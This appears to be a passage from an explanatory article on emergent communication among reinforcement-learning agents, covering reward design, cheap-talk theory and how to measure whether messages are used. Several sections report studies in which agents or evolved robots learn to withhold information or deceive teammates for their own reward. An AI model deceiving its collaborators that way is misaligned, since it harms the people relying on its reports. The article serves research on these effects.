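A gains nothing directly by speaking under the individual reward, even though both agents would do much better if both spoke. Under the all-or-nothing reward, A's message adds only 7/64 to the expected reward while B is silent, because B's arrival counts only if A also guesses correctly.

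The size of the vocabulary also limits the reward. With M different messages, B can make at most M different guesses, so its chance of success is at most M/8. Each extra message adds 1/16 to the fraction reward until there are eight, and further messages add nothing.

### Why silence can persist

If B ignores messages, A gains nothing by speaking, and if A's messages are random, B gains nothing by listening. Meaningless messages are therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent arrives 1/8 of the time. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes this equilibrium and reports that agents often fail to use a message channel at all. As with the heavy gate, both agents have to change to leave this equilibrium, but here an agent that changes alone loses nothing.

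Silence might therefore seem easy to escape. As soon as A's messages depend even slightly on B's goal, B should start to gain from listening. This is true when all eight cells are equally likely, but Eccles and colleagues point out that it can fail when one choice is clearly best without messages. Suppose B's goal is in one particular cell 30% of the time and in each of the other seven 10% of the time. A deliberately sends the right signal with probability q, and otherwise picks one of eight signals at random. B should follow a signal for one of the less common cells only if

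$$0.1\left(q+\frac{1-q}{8}\right) > 0.3\cdot\frac{1-q}{8} \;\Longleftrightarrow\; q>\frac{1}{5}.$$

Below that, B does best by guessing the common cell every time, so A can't find out which signals would help. Many training methods also give agents a bonus for varied behaviour, which pushes A's signals back towards randomness.

Researchers call it emergent communication when signals with no preset meaning acquire one because using them raises reward.

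### Names for places and routes

Kajić, Aygün and Precup (2020), in *Learning to cooperate*, studied the simplest navigation task of this kind. A sender sees the goal on a 5-by-5 grid and sends one symbol at the start of the episode. A receiver starts in the centre, knows its position and the symbol, and has to find the goal. The episode can end at random after any step and lasts 3, 5 or 10 steps on average, depending on the setting, so short routes succeed more often. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the receiver reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.

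With only one traveller, the fraction of travellers that arrive is 1 or 0, so the fraction reward reduces to this payment. (The all-or-nothing reward does too, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.)

Kajić and colleagues used five maps with different walls and varied the number of available messages. Performance rose with each added message, then levelled off at about eight or nine on most maps and at about four on the Pong map. One message can stand for a route, and the receiver will find any goal along it, so the agents need fewer messages than the 24 possible goals on the open map. Eight cells on that map lie exactly two steps from the centre, and a shortest route can pass through only one of them, so the agents need at least eight routes to cover every goal, and eight are enough. On Pong, the walls reduce this number to four.

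When there were too few messages for each route to have its own, the agents learned to use them to name regions. On a map with four rooms, for example, each of four messages could stand for one room. On the open map, the receiver searched the named region cell by cell until it found the goal. With nine messages, most named a route and a few named a single cell.

Some teams had two senders with two symbols each. On Pong, one sender learned to signal up or down and the other left or right, so together they could give four directions. Neither saw the other's symbol, and the only information they shared was the reward.

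These pairs and teams did about as well as a single agent that could see the goal. But Kajić and colleagues analysed the runs with the best learning and exploration settings, so their results don't show how often agents end up not communicating.

### Asking a teammate to do something

Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, gave each agent a private goal that could involve another agent. For example, the red agent might need the blue agent to go to the green landmark. Blue doesn't know this, so red has to tell it. Each agent saw the map in its own random orientation, so they couldn't use directions such as "left".

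Mordatch and Abbeel gave the agents a joint reward, which was the sum of every agent's reward over the whole episode rather than the fraction of goals achieved. They also penalized each utterance and a large vocabulary, and rewarded agents for correctly predicting other agents' goals. In tests, the part of the reward that measured physical performance averaged −0.39 with messages and −0.92 without. Agents that couldn't communicate all went to the middle of the landmarks.

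The agents developed separate symbols for landmarks, for actions such as going or looking, and for each other. They usually sent the symbol for "go" before the destination, because the listener could then start moving towards the middle of the landmarks while it waited for the rest. When there was only one landmark, they had no symbol for it. They avoided unnecessary symbols partly because of the vocabulary penalty, since under a pure fraction reward, having two symbols for the same landmark would not lower their reward.

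It was also easier for these agents to start communicating than it would have been with ordinary trial-and-error learning. Mordatch and Abbeel trained them by differentiating through a simulation of the whole task, including the messages. This let the training method calculate how a small change in one agent's message would affect the others' actions.

When the agents had no symbols but could see where others were looking, they pointed by gazing at the landmark. When they could see each other's positions but not their gaze, an agent led its teammate to the landmark by walking there, although the walk earned no reward of its own. When the teammate could neither see nor hear, the agent pushed it to the landmark. Because the agents shared one reward, each benefited from getting a teammate to the right place by any of these means.

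### Partners that hold each other's goals

In *Learning Translations*, Cope and McBurney (2024) built two tasks that resemble the eight-cell example. In the first, three agents move on a 5-by-5 grid for up to 10 steps. An agent sees its own goal only when it is at most one cell away, but it knows a teammate's goal to within one cell. The team loses 1 per step for each agent that hasn't arrived and gains 1 for each arrival. An agent that arrives at step 4 contributes −2, and one that never arrives contributes −10. The fraction reward would not depend on how long the agents took.

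In the other task, two agents drive to goals at two of eight fixed locations, and each knows only its partner's goal. An agent earns 500 for arriving, plus 200 times any reduction in its closest distance to the goal, minus 0.1 per step. One version also penalises driving into a pit. (The paper treats this as a cooperative game but lists the payments agent by agent.)

Cope and McBurney describe learning to speak as a chicken-and-egg problem, because a message can't increase the reward until a listener knows how to use it. They got around this by letting training corrections pass from the listener's network back through the message into the speaker's network.

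In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) removed the message channel. In their Revealing Goals task, four agents on a 5-by-5 grid see each other's goals but not their own. At each step, an agent either moves or reveals one of the four neighbouring cells, which shows every agent whether its own goal is there. All four receive 1 whenever any of them arrives, and the agent that arrived gets a new goal. The total reward over 50 steps is the number of arrivals, which can be more than four.

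An agent can inform its teammates by uncovering a goal, and also by its choice of which cell to reveal. Wang and colleagues gave agents a code that assigned a random message to each of the four reveal actions in advance, and the agents learned which message to send and how to use it. They scored 2.17 times as much as agents trained by value decomposition without the code. This is evidence that agents can learn to inform teammates through their actions once they have a code, but not that they would invent one.

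Revealing a cell takes a step the agent could have used to move, so the agent faces the same trade-off between its own arrival and its teammates' as when it backs out of the corridor.

One message can help several teammates at once. Suppose four agents each see everyone's goal but their own, and the eight cells are numbered from 0 to 7. If the goals of B, C and D are 3, 6 and 7, A adds them to get 16 and broadcasts the remainder after division by eight, which is 0. B can see the 6 and the 7, and only a 3 gives a remainder of 0, so B knows its goal is 3. C and D can work out theirs in the same way. A single message with eight possible values raises the expected fraction reward from 1/8 to 25/32. Wang and colleagues used this trick in agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The agents scored 24.91 out of 25, against 23.81 for the best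 earlier learning method.

### How to test whether agents use their messages

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish between positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, and positive listening, where messages change the receiver's behaviour. They found positive signalling without positive listening, which means a message can look meaningful without affecting anyone.

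Lowe and colleagues trained agents to play small games with random payoffs that differed between the two players, so the players did not share a reward. In the smallest games, a player's messages helped predict its own next move, scoring 0.20 on a measure of statistical dependence. The researchers then trained new players and replaced their messages with random ones before delivery. The score was still 0.20, although the original messages could no longer influence anything. The dependence arose because the same layers of the network produced both the move and the message. With separate networks, the score fell to 0.03.

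To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues change the message while keeping the situation the same, and see how much the receiver's action probabilities change. In a given situation, the causal influence of communication is

$$\text{CIC}=\sum_{m,a} p(m)\,p(a\mid m)\log\frac{p(a\mid m)}{p(a)},$$

where m is the message and a is the receiver's action. In the eight-cell example, the influence is 3 bits if B understands eight equally likely messages and 0 if it ignores them. In the largest games that Lowe and colleagues tested, changing the message had almost no effect 99.9% of the time.

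A simpler test is to change a trained team's messages and see whether its reward falls. Substituting another symbol from the usual vocabulary is more reliable than blanking the message, because a neural network can fail on any unfamiliar input. A blank may therefore lower the reward even if the messages contained no useful information. Kajić and colleagues tested teams of five senders by scrambling one sender's symbol at a time. Performance fell by 28% to 88%, depending on the sender, which is good evidence that the receiver used all five.

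The same kind of test gives a much weaker result in Hill and colleagues' two-agent grid. Replacing every message with a 0 lowered success by only 0.8 percentage points when the agents saw the whole grid, and by 1.6 points when they saw only part of it. Yet with the whole grid in view, one agent was three times as likely to move up after receiving a 0 as after receiving a 1. Both agents could see the same layout, so it may have determined both the message and the move.

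### Training agents to start talking

Eccles and colleagues turned signalling and listening into training aids. They trained the speaker to maximise

$$\lambda H(m)-\big(H(m\mid x)-H_{\text{target}}\big)^2,$$

where H(m) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of its messages overall, and H(m | x) is their entropy when the speaker's history x is known. The speaker should use many different messages overall but choose fairly predictably in any given situation. The weight λ and the target entropy are settings. The listener gets a bonus for

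$$\sum_a \left|\pi(a\mid x)-\bar\pi(a\mid x')\right|,$$

which is the difference between its action probabilities and a prediction of them based on its history with the messages removed, x′.

Neither term makes the messages useful by itself. A speaker could satisfy its term by reporting something irrelevant, and most ways of reacting to messages make performance worse. But once one agent attaches some meaning to messages, the other can learn from that.

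They tested these biases in two tasks. In one, each agent sees a handwritten digit, and both earn 1 if the listener gives the correct sum. In Treasure Hunt, a finder can see treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but can't reach it, while a collector can reach it but has to search. Both earn 1 per treasure, and a new one then appears. As in the grid of Kajić and colleagues, only one agent collects, but the reward counts repeated successes instead of a single arrival. The share of 50 runs that led to useful communication was:

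| Training aid | Sum of digits | Treasure Hunt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening bias | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling bias | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

In the digit task, the signalling bias first made listening more valuable, and the listening bias first made speaking more valuable, as the theory predicts.

The biases got agents to communicate, but the code they learned was often poor. In a typical Treasure Hunt run, the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel, so when it wasn't, the collector had to search the other three. The collector did act on the messages. When Eccles and colleagues kept sending it the symbol for the rightmost tunnel, it reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average instead of 101.

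### Learned and designed messages

More recent experiments have had mixed results with learned messages. Hill and colleagues compared them with a partly designed alternative on larger grids where agents could see only two cells away. In the designed version, an agent uses a learned model to imagine its next three steps, then compresses this plan into a message. The reward is the same as on their small grid, where only a joint success pays, so it is closer to all-or-nothing than to the fraction. The success rates were:

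| Grid | No messages | Learned messages | Messages about plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 by 10 | 0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 by 15 | 0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

The learned and designed messages also differed in size. A learned message was a single bit, while a message about plans had eight parts with eight possible values each, or 24 bits. However, a larger channel didn't help the purely learned version. With more than three possible messages per step, none of the configurations Hill and colleagues tried got above 1% success. This fits the problem of credit assignment, because a larger vocabulary gives the agents more choices to evaluate using the same rare reward.

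Learned messages also failed when each agent could see only its teammate's goal, which is when a message should be most valuable. The reward may have contributed. In the eight-cell example, the first useful message is worth 7/64 under the all-or-nothing reward, a quarter of its value under the fraction reward. Cope and McBurney's agents learned a similar task, but their reward counted each agent's arrival separately and their training method passed corrections through the messages.

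Learning from reward alone can still work on a small grid. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two agents separately on a 5-by-5 grid with two items. Each agent sees the value of only one item, and both have to pick up the more valuable one at the same moment. Each earns 1 plus a speed bonus if they succeed and −1 if they fail, so the reward is shared and depends on joint success, like the all-or-nothing reward. With four symbols to choose from at each step, the agents succeeded more than 95% of the time.

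When Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues paired an agent from a successful pair with a copy of itself, it failed. It had learned to understand only its partner's symbols, because the shared reward gave the pair no incentive to use the same code in both directions. Training agents with several partners, or sometimes with copies of themselves, encouraged them to develop a code that each agent could both speak and understand.

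Codes from separate training runs usually don't match either, because any symbol could have come to mean anything. Cope and McBurney addressed this by training a newcomer in its own team, then teaching it to translate between that team's code and another's. In the gridworld, recordings of 100 episodes were enough for the newcomer to replace a member of the other team without lowering that team's reward.

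### Honest messages that mislead a team

A shared reward removes the motive for lying to teammates, but honest messages can still lead them to the wrong place. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026) simulated four agents searching a 50-by-50 grid for one target. Depending on the version, a search succeeds if at least two, three or four agents reach the target within 200 steps. The agents follow fixed rules and receive no reward, so the results show how messages affect the search, not what agents learn to send.

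Each agent keeps a map of how likely the target is to be in each cell, and heads for the likeliest one. Farr and colleagues compared four rules for sharing this information:

| What agents send | At least two arrive | At least three arrive | All four arrive | Failed searches that end in agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40.4% | 11.7% | 1.6% | – |
| Likeliest cell, every step | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.5% | 96–97% |
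| Five likeliest cells, every step | 63.9% | 62.8% | 61.1% | 99% |
| Five likeliest cells, only after a large change | 73.4% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 6–17% |

The average fraction of agents that arrive equals the average of the probabilities that at least one, two, three and four arrive, so the success rates also put limits on it. It is between 24% and 38% without messages, and between 39% and 54% when agents share their most likely cell. Sharing that cell probably raised the fraction even though it didn't make two agents more likely to arrive, because the agents then nearly always arrived together or not at all. The fraction was between 63% and 72% when they constantly shared five cells, and between 72% and 79% when they shared them only after a large change.

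Constant sharing is a problem because agents count the same evidence repeatedly. If one agent becomes slightly too confident about a cell, its message makes the others more confident, and their messages then reinforce its belief. All four head for the same wrong area and leave the rest of the grid unsearched. The problem gets worse as the grid grows. On a 100-by-100 grid, 54.9% of all searches with constant sharing of five cells failed with the agents in agreement, compared with 3.5% when they shared only after a large change.

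Under the better rule, an agent sends a message only if the entropy of its map has changed by at least 0.2 nats (about 0.3 bits) since its last message. An agent that has found nothing usually stays quiet, so its teammates keep searching elsewhere. When an agent sees the target, it becomes much more certain and tells them at once. The agents sent 19 to 26 messages per search instead of more than 1,500.

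Farr and colleagues expect agents trained to maximise success to learn to avoid these false agreements, but haven't tested this. The fraction reward would give an agent a reason to withhold a message that sends everyone the wrong way. To learn this from constant sharing, though, the agent would have to work out which of more than 1,500 messages had misled the team.

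## How do messages change when agents' rewards differ?

Agents that share one reward have no incentive to mislead each other, but agents with individual rewards may if they compete for the same thing.

Suppose only one goal cell is still free. It is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and it holds only one agent. A knows which room it is in and goes there. B doesn't know and has time to try only one room. If B picks the wrong room, A reaches the cell 80% of the time. If B picks the right one, one of the two always reaches the cell, and each has a 50% chance of being the one. A's expected payoff is:

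| Reward | B picks the right room | B picks the wrong room | What A wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual reward | 0.5 | 0.8 | To mislead B |
| Fraction reward | 0.5 | 0.4 | To inform B |
| All-or-nothing reward | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Mixed reward, w = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | To mislead B |

Under the mixed reward, A has an incentive to inform B if 0.5 > 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w), that is, if w < 1/4.

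Even if A has a motive to mislead B, it can't do so reliably, because B learns too. If A's messages usually indicated the wrong room, B would do better by going to the other one. In equilibrium, A's messages therefore carry no information about which room is right, and B finds it half the time.

An agent whose interests conflict with its listener's can withhold information by staying silent or by sending signals that don't depend on what it knows. It can also deceive the listener, but only as long as the listener acts on its messages.

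### How much can a sender credibly say?

Most conflicts are only partial. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information a sender can convey when its interests partly conflict with the receiver's. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. The messages are "cheap talk", which Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe as free to send, not binding on the sender and impossible to verify.

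In a navigation version, the receiver's target is somewhere along a 100-metre corridor, with every position equally likely, and only the sender knows where. The receiver wants to stop at the target, but the sender wants it to stop b metres further on, to keep the entrance clear. Each agent loses the square of the distance between the stopping point and the one it wanted.

The sender can't credibly name the exact spot, because if the receiver believed it, the sender would always add b metres. Crawford and Sobel proved that, in equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the target. With b = 10, it can say "in the first 30 metres" or "in the last 70", and the receiver goes to the middle of that interval, at 15 or 65 metres. If the target is at exactly 30 metres, the sender wants the receiver to stop at 40, which is 25 metres from both stopping points,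 so either message suits the sender equally well.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, gives the general rule for this case. Each interval must be 4b longer than the one before it, so N intervals fit into 100 metres only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 100:

| Distance b between the two preferred stopping points | Most intervals the sender can distinguish |
| --- | --- |
| 1 metre | 7 |
| 2 metres | 5 |
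| 5 metres | 3 |
| 10 metres | 2 |
| 25 metres or more | 1 (no information) |

This hurts the sender too. With b = 10, its average loss is about 408 in equilibrium, but it would be 100 if the sender could commit to telling the truth and the receiver believed it.

Honesty can be easier to sustain in a gridworld, because a sender can't exaggerate by just a little. Suppose the target can only be at 0, 25, 50 or 75 metres. With b = 10, an honest message leaves the receiver 10 metres short of where the sender wants it, while naming the next position takes it 15 metres too far. Full honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it remains one until b exceeds half the distance between positions.

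In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) trained a sender and a receiver whose targets were a fixed angle apart on a circle. The agents' interests are identical at 0° and opposed at 180°. The messages carried less information as the angle grew, and almost none from 120° upwards. Standard learning algorithms can therefore produce communication between agents whose interests partly conflict.

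The agents may stop communicating even when both could still gain from it. Suppose each agent's loss is the angle between the receiver's choice and that agent's target. Without information, each agent's loss averages 90°. If the targets are 120° apart, a choice halfway between them would reduce each agent's loss to 60°.

### Silence

Singh and colleagues studied when agents in IC3Net choose to speak and when they close their gates. They used three versions of the predator-prey task, in which a predator that has reached the prey earns 0.05n, 0.05 or 0.05/n per step, where n is the number of predators there. The versions therefore differ in how a second arrival affects the first predator:

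| Version | Reward per step when alone on the prey | Reward per step after a second arrival | How often predators speak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative, 0.05n | 0.05 | 0.10 | Almost always |
| Mixed, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Sometimes |
| Competitive, 0.05/n | 0.05 | 0.025 | Rarely, and not after arriving |

Even the cooperative version isn't the fraction reward, because a predator that is still searching gains nothing from a teammate's arrival.

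In the competitive version, a predator that has reached the prey halves its own reward if it leads a second predator there, so it has good reason to stop communicating. The reason predators speak during the search is less obvious. Singh and colleagues point out that predators find the prey faster if they communicate early on, but a selfish predator gains more from listening than from speaking. The shared network probably helps explain why they speak, since an update that makes one searching predator speak makes them all more likely to.

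In this experiment, Singh and colleagues also trained the prey, which couldn't move but could send messages. It earned 0.05 per step until a predator reached it, and it learned to stay silent in all three versions. It took longest to learn this in the cooperative version, probably because it used the same network as the predators, which were learning to send messages.

These agents had little opportunity to lie. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap-talk models, in which agents can lie without penalty, from models in which they can withhold information but not lie. IC3Net is closer to the second kind, because an agent's message is its own internal state and its main choice is whether to send it.

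Robots can also evolve to hide information. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, bred robots over many generations to find food in an arena. Each robot could emit blue light that the others could see. The first generations learned to find the food while flashing at random. As robots gathered around the food, their light revealed its location. The robots were competing for the food, so evolution soon favoured those that hid this information.

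They never stopped giving it away completely. According to Discover Magazine's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, after about 500 generations some 60% of the robots never lit up near food, while about 10% did so most of the time. A third of the robots were strongly attracted to blue light and another third avoided it. Mitri and colleagues explain that a light that reveals less also does less harm to the robot emitting it, so the pressure to hide weakened as the robots hid more. (Despite the magazine's headline, a robot that switches off its light near food is concealing information rather than signalling something false.)

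### Uninformative signals

Selfish agents may keep sending messages that mean nothing. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only how much the items were worth to itself. The agents took turns making proposals, and either could accept the other's latest one. If they ran out of turns before agreeing, both got nothing.

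A selfish agent earned the value of its own items. A "prosocial" agent earned the combined value of both agents' items, so a prosocial pair had a common payoff, although it measured the value of a division rather than a fraction of arrivals. In one condition, the agents could exchange strings of symbols with no preset meaning but couldn't see each other's proposals. The pairs obtained these shares of the highest possible combined value:

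| Pair | No communication | Symbols only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | 77% | 75% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% |

Selfish pairs gained nothing from exchanging symbols. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol, and the agents demanded all the items on every turn. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to infer the agents' hidden values from their messages. For the agent that moved second, it was right 81% of the time in prosocial pairs but only 25% of the time in selfish ones, where guessing without the messages gave 20%. The first agent's messages revealed little in either case. In prosocial pairs, this was because the second agent told the first what it valued, and the first worked out the best division.

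Selfish agents could still negotiate when they saw each other's proposals, and each obtained more than half of what the whole pool was worth to it. An accepted proposal determined who got what, so unlike a string of symbols, it couldn't be an empty promise. Cao and colleagues suspect that selfish agents might learn to use the symbols if they met repeatedly and could punish a partner for lying.

Noukhovitch and colleagues changed the negotiation game so that one agent's proposals stayed hidden, and selfish agents then learned to communicate. They argue that both agents have to benefit from communication, which is a weaker condition than sharing a reward. The earlier conclusion that language needs cooperation to emerge is therefore too strong.

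### Deception

An agent can deceive its teammates only if they rely on its messages. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) established this reliance by training a team to cooperate. They then retrained one member to maximise only its own reward while keeping the other members' policies fixed.

They used three gridworld tasks. In the path-planning task, 16 agents on a 12-by-12 grid each had an assigned goal, and no two could occupy the same cell. Over 50 steps, an agent generated a reward of 1 for every step it spent at its goal. The original team learned to maximise the sum of these rewards. This sum is proportional to the fraction of agents at their goals, added up over every step instead of measured once at the end, so it also favours early arrival.

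In the two coverage tasks, six agents explored a map, and an agent generated 1 whenever it entered a cell that nobody had visited. In the split version, only cells in the right half counted. The average returns per agent were:

| Task | Agent | Everyone cooperates | One selfish agent, no messages from it | One selfish agent, with messages | After the team retrains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
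| Coverage | Selfish agent | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Coverage | Each of the others | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Split coverage | Selfish agent | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Split coverage | Each of the others | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Path planning | Selfish agent | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
| Path planning | Each of the others | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Blumenkamp and Prorok report that messages raised the selfish agent's return by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning. These gains are relative to a selfish agent that can't send messages, which puts it at a disadvantage. In path planning, for example, agents can't see each other, so they don't know when to make way for one that sends nothing. Compared with an average member of the original team, the selfish agent that could send messages earned 55%, 72% and 30% more.

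In the path-planning experiment, the agent that ignored the others' rewards earned 8.6 more than an average member of the original team, while the other fifteen lost about 20 each, or roughly 300 in total. Under the original team reward, the same behaviour would have greatly reduced the agent's own reward.

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a neural network to reconstruct the cooperative agents' observations from their messages. When they applied it to the selfish agent's messages, the reconstructions were false about which cells the agent had visited or where its goal was. This could also happen if the agent were using a new but honest code. However, its teammates still interpreted messages using the old code, and in the coverage task their own estimates of which cells the team had visited became wrong too. Together with the teammates' lower returns, this is good evidence of deception.

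The selfish agent had an unusual advantage in training because its updates took into account how its messages changed the other agents' action probabilities. An agent learning only from its own actions and rewards would have to discover these effects by trial and error.

Once the rest of the team could learn again, it recovered most of its losses, and the selfish agent earned less reward than an agent that sent no messages. This agrees with the theory that listeners stop trusting messages that mislead them. But Blumenkamp and Prorok didn't train both sides at the same time, leaving that to future work, so the experiment doesn't show whether the selfish agent could have found new ways to deceive the team.

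In one study, deceptive messages emerged when agents competed for limited rewards or contested resources. As a control, the researchers put the selfish agent alone in one half of a divided map and the others in the other half, but let them all communicate. The selfish agent then earned the same with or without messages. A purely individual reward therefore wasn't enough to produce deception; misleading the others also had to leave more for the selfish agent.

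### Robots that evolve to signal

Deception can evolve even when agents don't start out as a trusting team. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) bred colonies of robots that could signal with light. According to *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* (2020), the robots had to find food in an arena that also contained identical-looking poison.

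Floreano and colleagues varied whether robots in a colony were genetically similar or unrelated, and whether selection acted on individual robots or whole colonies. Useful signals evolved readily when colony members were similar and when selection acted on colonies. When selection acted on unrelated individuals, robots evolved deceptive signals and their colonies performed worse.

Selecting whole colonies resembles a shared reward, because every member succeeds or fails together. Relatedness has a similar effect. In *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024), a review of such experiments, the condition for altruism is Hamilton's rule, which says that helping evolves if

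$$r \times \text{benefit to the recipient} > \text{cost to the helper},$$

where r is their relatedness. In the free-cell example, informing B lowers A's chance of arriving by 0.3 and raises B's by 0.5, so r has to be above 0.6.

The mixed reward leads to the same threshold. An agent's own arrival counts for w + (1 − w)/N and a teammate's for (1 − w)/N, so the teammate's relative weight is

$$r = \frac{1-w}{1-w+Nw}.$$

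For two agents, r is above 0.6 exactly when w is below 1/4. Unrelated robots under individual selection correspond to w = 1, and genetically identical robots to w = 0.

*Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) also relates a swarm's performance to how closely each robot's interests match the group's and how much each robot benefits from helping its relatives.

### The same rewards can lead to different messages

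The rewards alone don't always determine whether agents are honest. In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) trained agents on a game in which a professor writes recommendation letters to an employer. One third of the students are strong. The employer earns 1 for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one, while the professor earns 1 for every student hired. Three outcomes are of interest:

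| What happens | Professor's expected reward per student | Employer's expected reward per student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The employer ignores the letters and hires nobody | 0 | 0 |
| The professor recommends only strong students | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The professor recommends all strong students and half the weak ones | 2/3 | 0 |

All three emerged in training, depending on the algorithm. With ordinary policy gradients, the employer learned to ignore the letters, as cheap-talk theory predicts, because the professor wants the employer to hire every student, whatever the truth. With DIAL, which passes training corrections from the receiver back to the sender, the professor learned to write honest letters. Those corrections train the professor to help the employer, so they have much the same effect as changing the professor's reward.

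The partly deceptive letters came from methods with an "obedience constraint", which penalises the sender for messages that the receiver would do better not to follow. The professor then has to include enough truth to keep the employer listening. The total reward is 2/3 for both honest and partly deceptive letters, but deception shifts the employer's share to the professor. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's path-planning task, by contrast, deception destroyed most of the team's total reward.

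Lin and colleagues also tested a navigation task on 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 grids, each with one red and one green apple. The sender sees both apples but can't move, so it sends messages to a receiver that can move but can't see them. The sender earns a reward when the receiver reaches the red apple, but the receiver earns one only for reaching the green apple. Each agent also loses reward at every step according to the receiver's distance from the apple that agent wants. Learning worked best when the sender's updates accounted for how its messages changed the receiver's actions. If both agents instead earned the sum of their rewards, the sender would have no reason to hide the green apple's location.

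### Can competing senders keep each other honest?

A receiver may do better by consulting several senders, even when none of them shares its interests. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), a theoretical paper, finds that competition between misaligned senders can force them to be fully informative in equilibrium.

Wolitzky describes a simpler mechanism for two senders that both know the truth. If their messages match, the receiver acts on them. If they differ, the receiver does something that both senders dislike. Neither sender can then gain by being the only one to lie.

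Suppose A and a third agent, C, both know where the free cell is and both want it. B goes to the room they name if they agree, and otherwise blocks the way to both rooms. If only one of them lies, that agent loses its chance of reaching the cell. But B also gives up its chance when it blocks, so it might not learn to block from its own reward, and the designer may have to build the response in.
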